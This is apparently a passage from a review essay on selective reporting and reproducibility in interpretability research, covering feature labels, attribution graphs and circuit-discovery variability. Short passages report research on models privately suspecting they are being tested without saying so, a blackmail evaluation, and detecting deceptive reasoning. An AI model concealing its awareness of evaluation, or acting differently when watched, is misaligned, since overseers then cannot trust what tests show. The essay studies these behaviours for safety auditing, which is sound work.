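The obvious remedy is to print examples from every level of activation. There are two common ways to divide the range, and their results can look very different. Templeton and colleagues split the range from zero to the maximum into even intervals and drew random examples from each. The other way is to rank all the activations and cut the ranking into ten groups of equal size, called deciles.

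Take an invented feature that is active on 10,000 tokens, with a maximum activation of 10.

| Activation | Number of tokens | Share of all activations | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 8,000 | 80% | 5% |
| 2–4 | 1,400 | 14% | 30% |
| 4–6 | 400 | 4% | 80% |
| 6–8 | 150 | 1.5% | 100% |
| 8–10 | 50 | 0.5% | 100% |

If a page showed the same number of examples from each row, about 63% of them would fit the label, which is the average of the last column. Only 13% of all 10,000 activations fit. The page would overstate how well the label fits, even with no false or hand-picked examples, because it would give the 50 strongest activations as much space as the 8,000 weakest.

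Sampling equally from deciles corrects this. Each decile holds 1,000 activations, so about 13% of the examples would fit the label. But eight of the ten deciles would contain only activations below 2, and those in the top decile would range from moderate to extreme. With five examples per decile, a reader would have less than a 25% chance of seeing any of the 50 strongest activations. Even intervals are therefore better for showing how a feature's meaning changes with strength, though deciles are better for showing what it usually does.

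The commenter proposed weighting activations by strength. If each activation counts in proportion to the midpoint of its interval, about 30% of the total fits the label. None of the three figures is wrong, but if an author reports only one without saying which, readers can't tell what it measures.

The critique proposes printing, beside each interval, the percentage of activations that fall in it. This is easy to do and would remove most of the confusion, because a reader who sees "0.5% of activations" next to the top five examples will not mistake them for typical ones. The percentages would also help when an author hides weak activations altogether.

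A sample of passages where a feature is active cannot show where it should have been active but was not. Templeton and colleagues found these misses harder to measure, partly because it is difficult to gather text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active feature on average each time. The critic suggested searching a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how active the feature is on every occurrence, a larger test that anyone with access to the model could run.

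### Coffee and coffins in Llama 3.1

Outsiders could not rerun the Claude experiments, because Anthropic does not publish the model. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, instead tried to reproduce the main results on an open model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They used a public set of sparse autoencoders, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the feature labels.

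The basic results held up. The researchers picked a feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" for its clear meaning and normal activation pattern. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, but missed some specialised ones such as "ristretto". The researchers wrote sentences to match each of the four scores in Anthropic's test, and the feature's activation rose with the score. Strengthening the feature changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

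Then they looked for features that would fail. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature labelled as Morocco was also active on "morsel" and "morals". Another was supposed to detect drinks, particularly wine and coffee, but it was active after phrases such as "cup of", even when the next word was "poison", and inactive on the word "coffee" alone. A feature with a label about climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

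Labels didn't reliably show whether two features behaved alike. Three features in different layers had the same description, "references to coffee", but responded differently to the same text. Layer 18 alone had five coffee-related features. For each of the five, the researchers chose ten terms that fit its description better than the other four descriptions, and measured how strongly all five features responded. The feature with the matching description responded most strongly in only two of the five cases.

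Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they also hand-picked these counterexamples. They write that they lacked the resources to be representative, and argue that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern about relying on the method where safety is at stake. That is a reasonable argument against trusting labels without checking them. But it doesn't show how many labels are wrong, or that Anthropic's features, which come from a different model and a much larger autoencoder, fail at the same rate.

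A feature can be consistent even when its label is wrong. The "coff" feature is quite consistent, since both its activations and the effect of suppressing it concern the same four letters. Its description was wrong, and a few well-chosen test words such as "coffin" would have exposed the error. Ronge and colleagues see this as a deeper problem, because the aim was to find human concepts and a string of letters is not one. They may be right about that feature, but the coffee feature in layer 18 passed most of the same tests. Their paper gives good reason to test each feature before using it, but weaker reason to give up on features in general.

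### Features from networks with random weights

All of these examples come from trained networks. Heap and colleagues used networks with random weights as a null control, as the saliency-map tests did. They compared trained and random versions of the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In a harsher control, they replaced each word's usual numerical code with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

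They drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. To score a feature's description, they had a language model use it to judge which of several passages had the right words marked. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between the scores for trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

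The noise control fits the idea that random networks score well because they pass their input along. A word like "file" normally enters the network as the same numbers every time, and the scores fell sharply when the researchers removed that consistency.

To test how simple the features were, Heap and colleagues measured how a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of its total activation that falls on token t in its top examples, the entropy is

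H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature active only on "file" has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features respond to more abstract things. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise like this. Entropy is a crude measure, since a feature can be spread over many words without any coherent meaning, and the noise control had high entropy throughout. But it separated trained from random networks, and the standard scores did not.

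Supporters of sparse autoencoders had raised much the same point when the first version of the paper appeared in 2025. In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that single-token features are the easiest to describe, and that all three random-network features they had seen in the paper's appendix were of this kind. Others pointed out that Anthropic had run a similar test in 2023 on a one-layer model. The features from its random version were either single tokens or collections of text that Anthropic's researchers could not make sense of. Another participant blamed the way researchers evaluate autoencoders, and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse than those from real ones.

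Heap and colleagues do not dispute this, and they say explicitly that their result does not imply that autoencoders learn nothing from trained networks. They first titled their paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", but the title of the version that the ICLR machine-learning conference accepted for 2026 attributes the problem to the metrics. The remaining dispute is fairly narrow, because both sides accept that a high average score is weak evidence and that features from trained networks are often richer.

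### Partly random autoencoders and the 2026 work on scoring

Korznikov and colleagues ran the complementary experiment, with a trained network and a partly random autoencoder. Their near-tie in interpretability scores came from the mildest of three versions, in which each feature's direction could change during training but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point (1 means identical). Up to 36% of a direction's squared length could therefore still come from training. When they instead fixed the encoder at random values, so that chance largely determined which texts activated each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

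The researchers' scoring method covers more than the top examples. A language model wrote each description from up to 15 of the strongest passages, and a second model then used the description to judge which of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of them did, at varying strengths. Some features from the partly random autoencoders still scored well enough to make attractive examples. Among 200 randomly chosen features from each version, the best-scoring ones had labels such as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". A figure showing only those features would be as persuasive as most published ones.

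Like Heap's team, Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how sparse autoencoders are evaluated, not a verdict on the autoencoders themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new type of autoencoder should show that it clearly beats the partly random versions.

Other researchers have examined the scores themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that a score based on a written description depends on both how interpretable the feature is and how good the description is. An interpretable feature with a poor description will score badly, as the "coff" feature might. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for these autoencoders, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. The others varied more than expected when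 Chanin rescored the same autoencoder with a new random seed. A team can therefore inflate a score by rescoring the same autoencoder several times and reporting only the best result.

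## Anthropic's attribution graphs: selection that the authors declared

A team that shows only its successes can at least tell readers so. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers wrote that their cases were successes and estimated how often the method had worked. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains the method and tests it more systematically.

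### From one prompt to a diagram

The first example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might have memorised that answer, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The published diagram supports the two-step explanation. An arrow runs from a box labelled "Dallas" to one labelled "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".

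The researchers trace features instead of Haiku's own neurons. To find these features, they train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of the parts of Haiku that process information at each token. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives. It has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Replacing those parts of Haiku with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The transcoder's normalised error for Haiku is 21.7%. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions.

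Haiku also has attention layers, which move information from one token to another. The transcoder does not replace these, and the researchers copy the attention pattern from Haiku's original run. The Dallas graph can therefore show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why Haiku moved it there.

To make the replacement model match Haiku on one prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. Because these nodes guarantee exactly the same output, the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. An error node has arrows leading out but none leading in, so the explanation leaves out whatever caused that part of the computation.

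The program can now draw an attribution graph, in which each active feature is a node. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight connecting the two on this prompt. A negative value means that s suppresses t. Inactive features do not appear, even if the answer depends on something having switched them off.

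Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the arrows, scales the arrows into each node so that they add up to 1, and puts the results in a matrix A. The total influence of each node on every other is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. The program removes nodes and arrows with little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect on a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph.

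| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then work by hand, labeling the features and grouping those with similar roles into supernodes, which become the boxes in the diagram. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only the "Texas" part matters on this prompt, so they left the rest out of the box. For a prompt about Michael Jordan, they grouped the relevant features with one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed, and they leave readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

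The final diagram also leaves out features the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as those that indicate a prompt is about mathematics. For this reason, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain. The pruned graph has a completeness score, but the simplified diagram that most readers look at does not.

The text of the Biology paper includes some details that the simple Dallas story omits. Haiku also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which operates alongside the two-step route. Another feature lowers the probability of "Austin" just when it is the likely next word, and the researchers are not sure why.

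### Pruning compared with cropping

Pruning a graph, like cropping a photograph of a protein blot, removes evidence that could change how a reader understands what is left. But a program makes most of the cuts to a graph by a stated rule, and Lindsey and colleagues published fuller graphs in an interactive viewer beside their case studies. Readers can click on a node, see the text that activates it and follow its connections. Readers who want to see an uncropped blot usually have to ask the authors for it.

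Pruning can also make the evidence for a claim look weaker. In one case study, Haiku had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and the researchers argued that it used largely the same features each time. The paper reports that 20 of the 27 features in the boxes they labelled multilingual were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

The viewer's graphs are also pruned, and for the Biology paper the researchers tagged some nodes of interest by hand so that the program would keep them. They also merged the error nodes from all layers into one per token, which makes the unexplained parts less conspicuous. Even an unpruned graph describes the replacement model rather than Haiku. The interface takes time to learn, and the paper says readers can follow the results without it, so many will probably see only the simple diagrams. The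 viewer also covers only the chosen prompts, and outsiders can't make graphs for other prompts because Anthropic does not release Haiku's weights.

### What the authors disclosed

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. "Satisfying" is their own judgement, and they say the share is hard to quantify precisely. They call the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

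Some of the failures in the companion paper show how the sample is biased. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" occurred earlier, but not that Haiku attended to it because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, without explaining how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. In both cases the missing step happens in the attention layers. On a request for malware in scrambled spelling, error nodes hid almost all of the computation. The successful cases therefore overrepresent computations that the transcoder captures well, and a reader who generalised from them would get a distorted picture of how Haiku works.

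In the best-known case study, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They take this as evidence that Haiku plans its rhymes.

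Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the transcoder sometimes lacks a feature for the planned word, so this figure can't serve as an estimate of how often Haiku plans.

In a separate test on 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. This measures how often they could impose a plan, not how often Haiku makes one. The paper labels the lines it prints from this test as success cases, although one of the "rabbit" lines ends in "hare".

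Anthropic described the work to general readers as studies of "simple tasks representative of ten crucial model behaviors". This is compatible with the paper's phrase "biased sample", since a task can be typical of a kind of behaviour even if the researchers chose it because their method worked on it. But a reader could easily take "representative" to mean that the method usually works this well.

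### Fixing the labels before the experiments

Because a graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test it by intervening on Haiku. They set the features in one box to a negative multiple of their normal activation and measure how the other boxes and the answer change. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found using a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

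Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before they measured these effects. Otherwise, a researcher who found that suppressing the "Texas" box did nothing could move features in and out of it until the experiment worked. The team also tried to settle on each case before running its experiments, which makes it harder to favour cases where the experiments succeed. Readers have to trust the team's account of this order because it did not formally preregister its hypotheses.

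Fixing the labels also leaves the layer and strength of an intervention open to choice. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This inflates the apparent effect, just as reporting the best of several runs does. To make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their activation on an ordinary prompt. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, an experiment at that strength is weak evidence about what the features do at their usual level.

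Part of the check can't fail because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. The effects on features before that layer will always agree with the direct connections in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that validation is trivial in these cases, and rely mostly on changes in the model's answer.

The companion paper also tested the graphs more broadly. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. When the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the results were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly different after that. The graphs therefore represent nearby effects reasonably well, but effects many layers away poorly.

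An arithmetic example in the same paper shows how easily a selected intervention could mislead. Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly through features that track the last digits. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if both last digits were 9. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Printing only the first result would have made the explanation look much more precise than it is. Ameisen and colleagues reported both and warned readers not to make too much of the pattern.

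### Existence proofs and claims that need a rate

Lindsey and colleagues defend their selected cases as "existence proofs", meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they can't guarantee it.

Olah and Jermyn had made the general case for this kind of work in a note of March 2024. Mature sciences often test a few known hypotheses against each other, and a single number can be enough to choose between them. In a young field, the right hypothesis may not have occurred to anyone yet. A nineteenth-century physicist listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions. Detailed observations can suggest new hypotheses in a way that an average can't. Olah and Jermyn also warned that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative research. They recommended checking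 that neither chance nor the instrument could have produced the pattern, a test that Hooke's cells pass.

The Dallas diagram does not pass this test by itself. The transcoder, the pruning rule and the people who grouped the features all shaped it, and people who know that Dallas is in Texas tend to look for a Texas box. The "Sacramento" experiment is much better evidence, because Haiku itself produced the answer, and that would be an odd coincidence if the features labelled "California" had nothing to do with California.

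Selection can also weaken an existence proof, if false successes are common enough. Suppose each prompt had a one in a thousand chance of producing a convincing but wrong result. A team that tried 200 prompts would have an 18% chance of finding at least one. The state-swapping result is safer because the researchers repeated the experiment with other places and got the corresponding changes, though places that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

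One well-tested success can therefore show that Haiku used an intermediate "Texas" step on this prompt. It can also refute a universal claim. If the interpretation of the rabbit poem is right, the poem refutes the claim that language models never prepare for a word several words ahead.

A single success can't show how common a mechanism is. The introduction to the Biology paper says that Haiku "routinely" uses several reasoning steps before it answers. That is a claim about frequency, and a biased sample of successes is poor support for it. The multilingual case study has better evidence for a general claim than its three prompts about the word "small" could provide. After examining individual prompts, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations and measured how many features each paragraph shared with its translation. They compared this with the overlap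 between unrelated paragraphs and found that features in the middle layers were the least tied to a particular language.

Lindsey and colleagues also argue that the best way to judge a method's value is by its case studies, just as the best way to judge a microscope is by the discoveries made with it. This is reasonable for exploration, because a researcher whose graph is unreadable can try another prompt, and a tool that works a quarter of the time may still lead to many discoveries. Casper's complaint about judging methods by their best cases is stronger when researchers must choose between two methods, or when someone wants to rely on one.

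A safety auditor often can't choose the prompt. If a model has behaved suspiciously in one conversation, the auditor needs to know how often the method would miss deceptive reasoning. The paper also acknowledges that there is a significant chance of missing a problem, so finding nothing would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Activations translated into text

Anthropic's newer method produces paragraphs of text instead of graphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true statements.

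The paper introduces its first examples as "curated excerpts", a warning readers need because the explanations make false claims about the text at a substantial rate. When the researchers reran the carrot poem on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations identified "rabbit" as the planned rhyme but also referred to lines that were not in the prompt. Like a cropped figure, an excerpt that kept the mention of "rabbit" and left out the invented lines would make the method look more accurate than it is. The paper also prints a long explanation of the poem with such inventions left in.

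Reusing a published prompt stops a team from searching for a new one that makes its method look good, although the earlier team had picked this poem because it worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited the explanation to describe a mouse, and used the difference between the two versions to change the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended only about half of the time.

Several other examples came from audits of models before release, where someone had already noticed odd behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that it took the user for a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, and later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These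 training examples strongly support the explanation because the method could not have influenced them. The researchers also disclose that a weaker example, an experiment on how the model responds to a stated reward, appears impossible to replicate on the public version of the model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how often models suspect, without saying so, that they are being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, generated an explanation for each token, and had an automated grader look for signs of suspicion. One suspicious explanation was enough to flag a transcript. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the models never voiced any suspicion.

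Random sampling protects against hand-picked tokens, but the rates depend heavily on the rule for flagging. With 50 tokens sampled per transcript, a grader that wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, independently each time, would flag nearly 5% of transcripts. The paper calls the rule arbitrary and recommends using the rates only for comparisons. Random sampling can also miss relevant tokens. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model voiced suspicion more often than the method detected suspicion, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to cover a response of several thousand.

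Anthropic attaches a general warning to work that is less finished. *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting. The warning indicates how much confidence to place in the work as a whole, but each figure still needs an explanation of how the authors chose its examples.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025), from OpenAI, describes a fixed rule for choosing features. The researchers compared a model before and after training that made it misbehave, and first selected the features whose activations differed most between the two versions. With a rule like this, nobody can pick a feature for its attractive label, and readers know that the selected features are extreme cases.

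Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda (2025) argued for judging interpretability work by how well it performs on objective tasks that stand in for a concrete safety goal. Under this approach, a figure can illustrate a measured result instead of being the only evidence for a claim. But Casper's request that researchers explain how they select tasks still applies.

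## One circuit analysed in thousands of ways

Anthropic's researchers estimated how often their method worked, but most circuit papers report only one or a few analyses. Readers can't tell from these whether someone else, using the same model and equally sensible settings, would have found the same circuit. Mahale (2026) tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity* by running a standard circuit analysis in 15,840 ways. When two of these analyses both produced an explanation, the explanations disagreed almost three-quarters of the time.

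### Finding a circuit by patching

Mahale studied a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", a model should continue with "Anna", the person who receives the book. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, can do this. Wang and colleagues found a circuit for the task by hand in their 2022 paper, which Casper credited for disabling its proposed circuit. Researchers have since written programs that search for circuits.

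*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that researchers look for circuits as well as features because a feature describes activations in isolation, while many behaviours depend on how several parts of a model interact across layers. In GPT-2 small, the parts are 144 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 12 feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Later parts can use the output of earlier ones, and each head has three separate inputs, which gives 32,491 connections. The circuit is the small subset of these connections that a search program keeps.

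Most of these programs build on activation patching. In the version that Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call noising, a value from a run on a corrupted prompt replaces the matching value in a run on the normal prompt. The corrupted prompt lacks the necessary clue, for example because Eva gives the book instead of Tom. With Y for the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom", the importance of a connection e is

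S(e) = Y(normal prompt, with e from the corrupted run) − Y(normal prompt)

If Y falls from 3 to 1, S is −2 and the connection matters. If Y stays at 3, the connection probably does not contribute, although other heads sometimes compensate when a researcher disables one.

Measuring every connection in this way would take about 65,000 runs for each prompt. Most programs therefore use an estimate called edge attribution patching:

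S(e) ≈ (a_corrupted − a_normal) · ∂Y/∂a

Here a is the activation that passes along the connection. A single gradient calculation covers all the connections, but the estimate is accurate only if Y changes roughly in proportion to a. The program averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest scores. The researcher then disables everything else and checks how well the circuit does the task.

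### Seven choices and 15,840 specifications

Mahale was interested in this partly because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file a description of the system's general logic. A circuit would be poor evidence for such a filing if another competent analyst could have submitted a filing that contradicted it.

The study varied seven choices: the quantity the search program tries to preserve, what replaces the activation of a disabled connection, how to corrupt the prompt, how to measure the circuit's performance, the threshold that determines its size, which of two prompt wordings to use, and the random seed. The seed selected the sample of prompts, and every run used the same GPT-2 small model. Every option came from published software.

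A specification is one complete set of these choices. In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed for psychology in 2016, researchers run every defensible specification and report how the conclusion varies. Readers can then count the researcher degrees of freedom that Simmons and colleagues had warned about.

Mahale preregistered 18,480 specifications and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. One of the seven search options crashed every time because of a bug in the software. Mahale left the bug in place, since the software was part of what the study was testing, and ran the remaining 15,840 specifications.

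A short program then turned each circuit into a claim, such as "early layers, distributed over many components". Mahale fixed this program in advance and used it instead of a language model, because a model might have described the same circuit differently each time. For 8,279 specifications, or 52%, no circuit satisfied the rule for choosing a size. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

### How often two analyses disagreed

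The flip rate F is the probability that two different specifications lead to different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. If five of ten specifications point to early layers, four to late layers and one to the middle, the sum of n_c(n_c − 1) is 5×4 + 4×3 + 1×0 = 32 and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 32/90, or about 64%. The most common claim, early layers, is supported by 50% of the specifications.

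In Mahale's study the flip rate was 73.2%, above the preregistered threshold of 20% for calling the claims unstable. The analyses produced nine different claims, so the flip rate could have been at most about 89%. The most common claim accounted for 41.1% of the analyses. Moving the boundaries between small, medium and large circuits left the flip rate between 70% and 77%.

The most common claim was that early layers and many components produced the behaviour. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that late layers and few components did. Across circuits of all sizes, 48% of claims were for early layers and 44% for late ones. A team that ran one specification and reported it truthfully could have published either kind of diagram.

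The circuits themselves had little in common. Mahale measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The median overlap was 4%, and only 1% of pairs overlapped by more than 80%. The mean overlap, 14%, was still about 45 times what chance would produce for circuits of the median size.

### Which choices mattered

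Mahale also calculated how much disagreement would remain if everyone agreed on one of the seven choices.

| Choice held fixed | Options planned | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Performance metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Replacement for disabled activations | 7 | 70.1% |
| Quantity the search preserves | 7 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Corruption of the prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
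| Seed | 5 | 73.1% |

The metric mattered most, but holding it fixed still left 59.4%. The seed made almost no difference. Showing that a result holds across five seeds of this kind would therefore reveal almost nothing about the choices that matter more, even though it would look careful.

The choices that most changed the circuits differed from those that most changed the claims. The combination of replacement method and prompt corruption accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric accounted for less than 1%. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would probably standardise the replacement method, which would barely reduce the disagreement between claims.

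### How circuit size affects the result

Circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. A circuit of 10,000 connections includes nearly a third of the network, so it hardly narrows down where the behaviour is located. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim. Judging by the published counts, this must be the most common claim, and these circuits make up 87% of those that support it. The contradiction between early and late layers is therefore largely between very large circuits and very small ones.

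Mahale checked this by comparing only circuits of equal size and leaving size out of the claim. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, which is a better estimate of how often reasonable analysts would disagree about location alone. But this average includes the largest circuits, for which the claims never flipped. With the full claims, the flip rate was between 34% and 58% at each size from 10 to 2,000 connections.

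Size also distorted the comparison with random circuits. Overall, random circuits of matching sizes had a flip rate of 67.7%, which made them seem more stable than the circuits the programs had found. But a random set of 1,000 connections touches every component in the network and always leads to the same claim. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the found circuits had a flip rate of 27.5% and the random ones 42.3%. This advantage came from circuits of up to 200 connections. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits were still more consistent. The programs find something real about the network, but not reliably enough for one diagram to represent the others.

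The study covers one model, one task and one software library. The rule that discarded 52% of specifications kept nearly all of those that used the comprehensiveness metric but only 22% of those that used the sufficiency metric. Comprehensiveness, one of the four metrics, therefore accounted for 52% of the surviving claims instead of the planned 25%, and a more balanced set could have given a different flip rate. Mahale preregistered a replication on another model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

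### Different circuits that may do the same computation

Makou and colleagues had already raised a serious objection to comparing circuits by their connections. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. They split the words into four sets by frequency in the training data and added a fifth, mixed set. A program removed connections one at a time if the output barely changed without them. They ran it three times on each set in each of five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

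The average overlap between circuits ranged from 37% to 79%, depending on the model and on whether the words came from the same band. Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit helped almost as much with words from the other bands. Yet circuits for rare and common words differed consistently, so a diagram of each would have suggested that the model handles the two kinds of word differently. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three searches on the same band. Across the five models, however, a circuit was on average almost exactly as accurate on the test words from another search as on those from its own search.

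The paper calls the apparent difference "phantom specialization" and suggests that search programs pick one of many equivalent circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests detected it.

If the same is true of indirect object identification, Mahale's flip rate mostly reflects which of many equivalent circuits a program happened to select. Mahale replied by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right. The paired circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but two circuits that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% if their errors were unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

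That reply is only partly convincing. A third of Mahale's circuits had just ten connections, and the smallest were right only about half the time. There is little reason to expect two circuits that can barely do the task to make the same mistakes, so their disagreement is weak evidence about circuits that work. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. This is better evidence, though such circuits make few mistakes to compare.

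The search method may explain part of the difference between the two papers. Mahale used gradient-based programs. Makou and colleagues tried one on their copying task, and it recovered 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, while their own slower method recovered 79% to 99% at the same circuit sizes.

Mahale's point about chance agreement also applies to one of Makou's results. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But the circuits were 88% to 96% accurate on average, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples by chance. A stronger test copied internal activations from a prompt in one frequency band to a prompt in another. In the same four models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time.

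The two papers used different models, tasks and search methods, so neither refutes the other. Both give reason not to call a single diagram *the* circuit for a task.

Makou and colleagues also found that the accuracy scores printed beside such diagrams can depend on connections the diagrams leave out. Researchers often test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including those not shown. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all five sets of words by 85 percentage points. Readers need to know whether a high score beside a sparse diagram comes from testing only the connections shown.

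### Variation across prompts and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined more models and tasks than Mahale, but fewer combinations of settings. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and a task about choosing a later year. They used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset at random from the original prompts, so some prompts appear more than once and others drop out. Across 100 such datasets for each model and task, the average overlap between circuits was 56%. The overlap was about 80% when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the originals. They tentatively suggest 80% under bootstrap resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

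The instability starts before any program selects a circuit. When the researchers measured each connection's effect exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation was often close to half the mean. With the faster gradient estimate, it often exceeded the mean. Small changes in the prompts can therefore push a connection above or below the cut-off.

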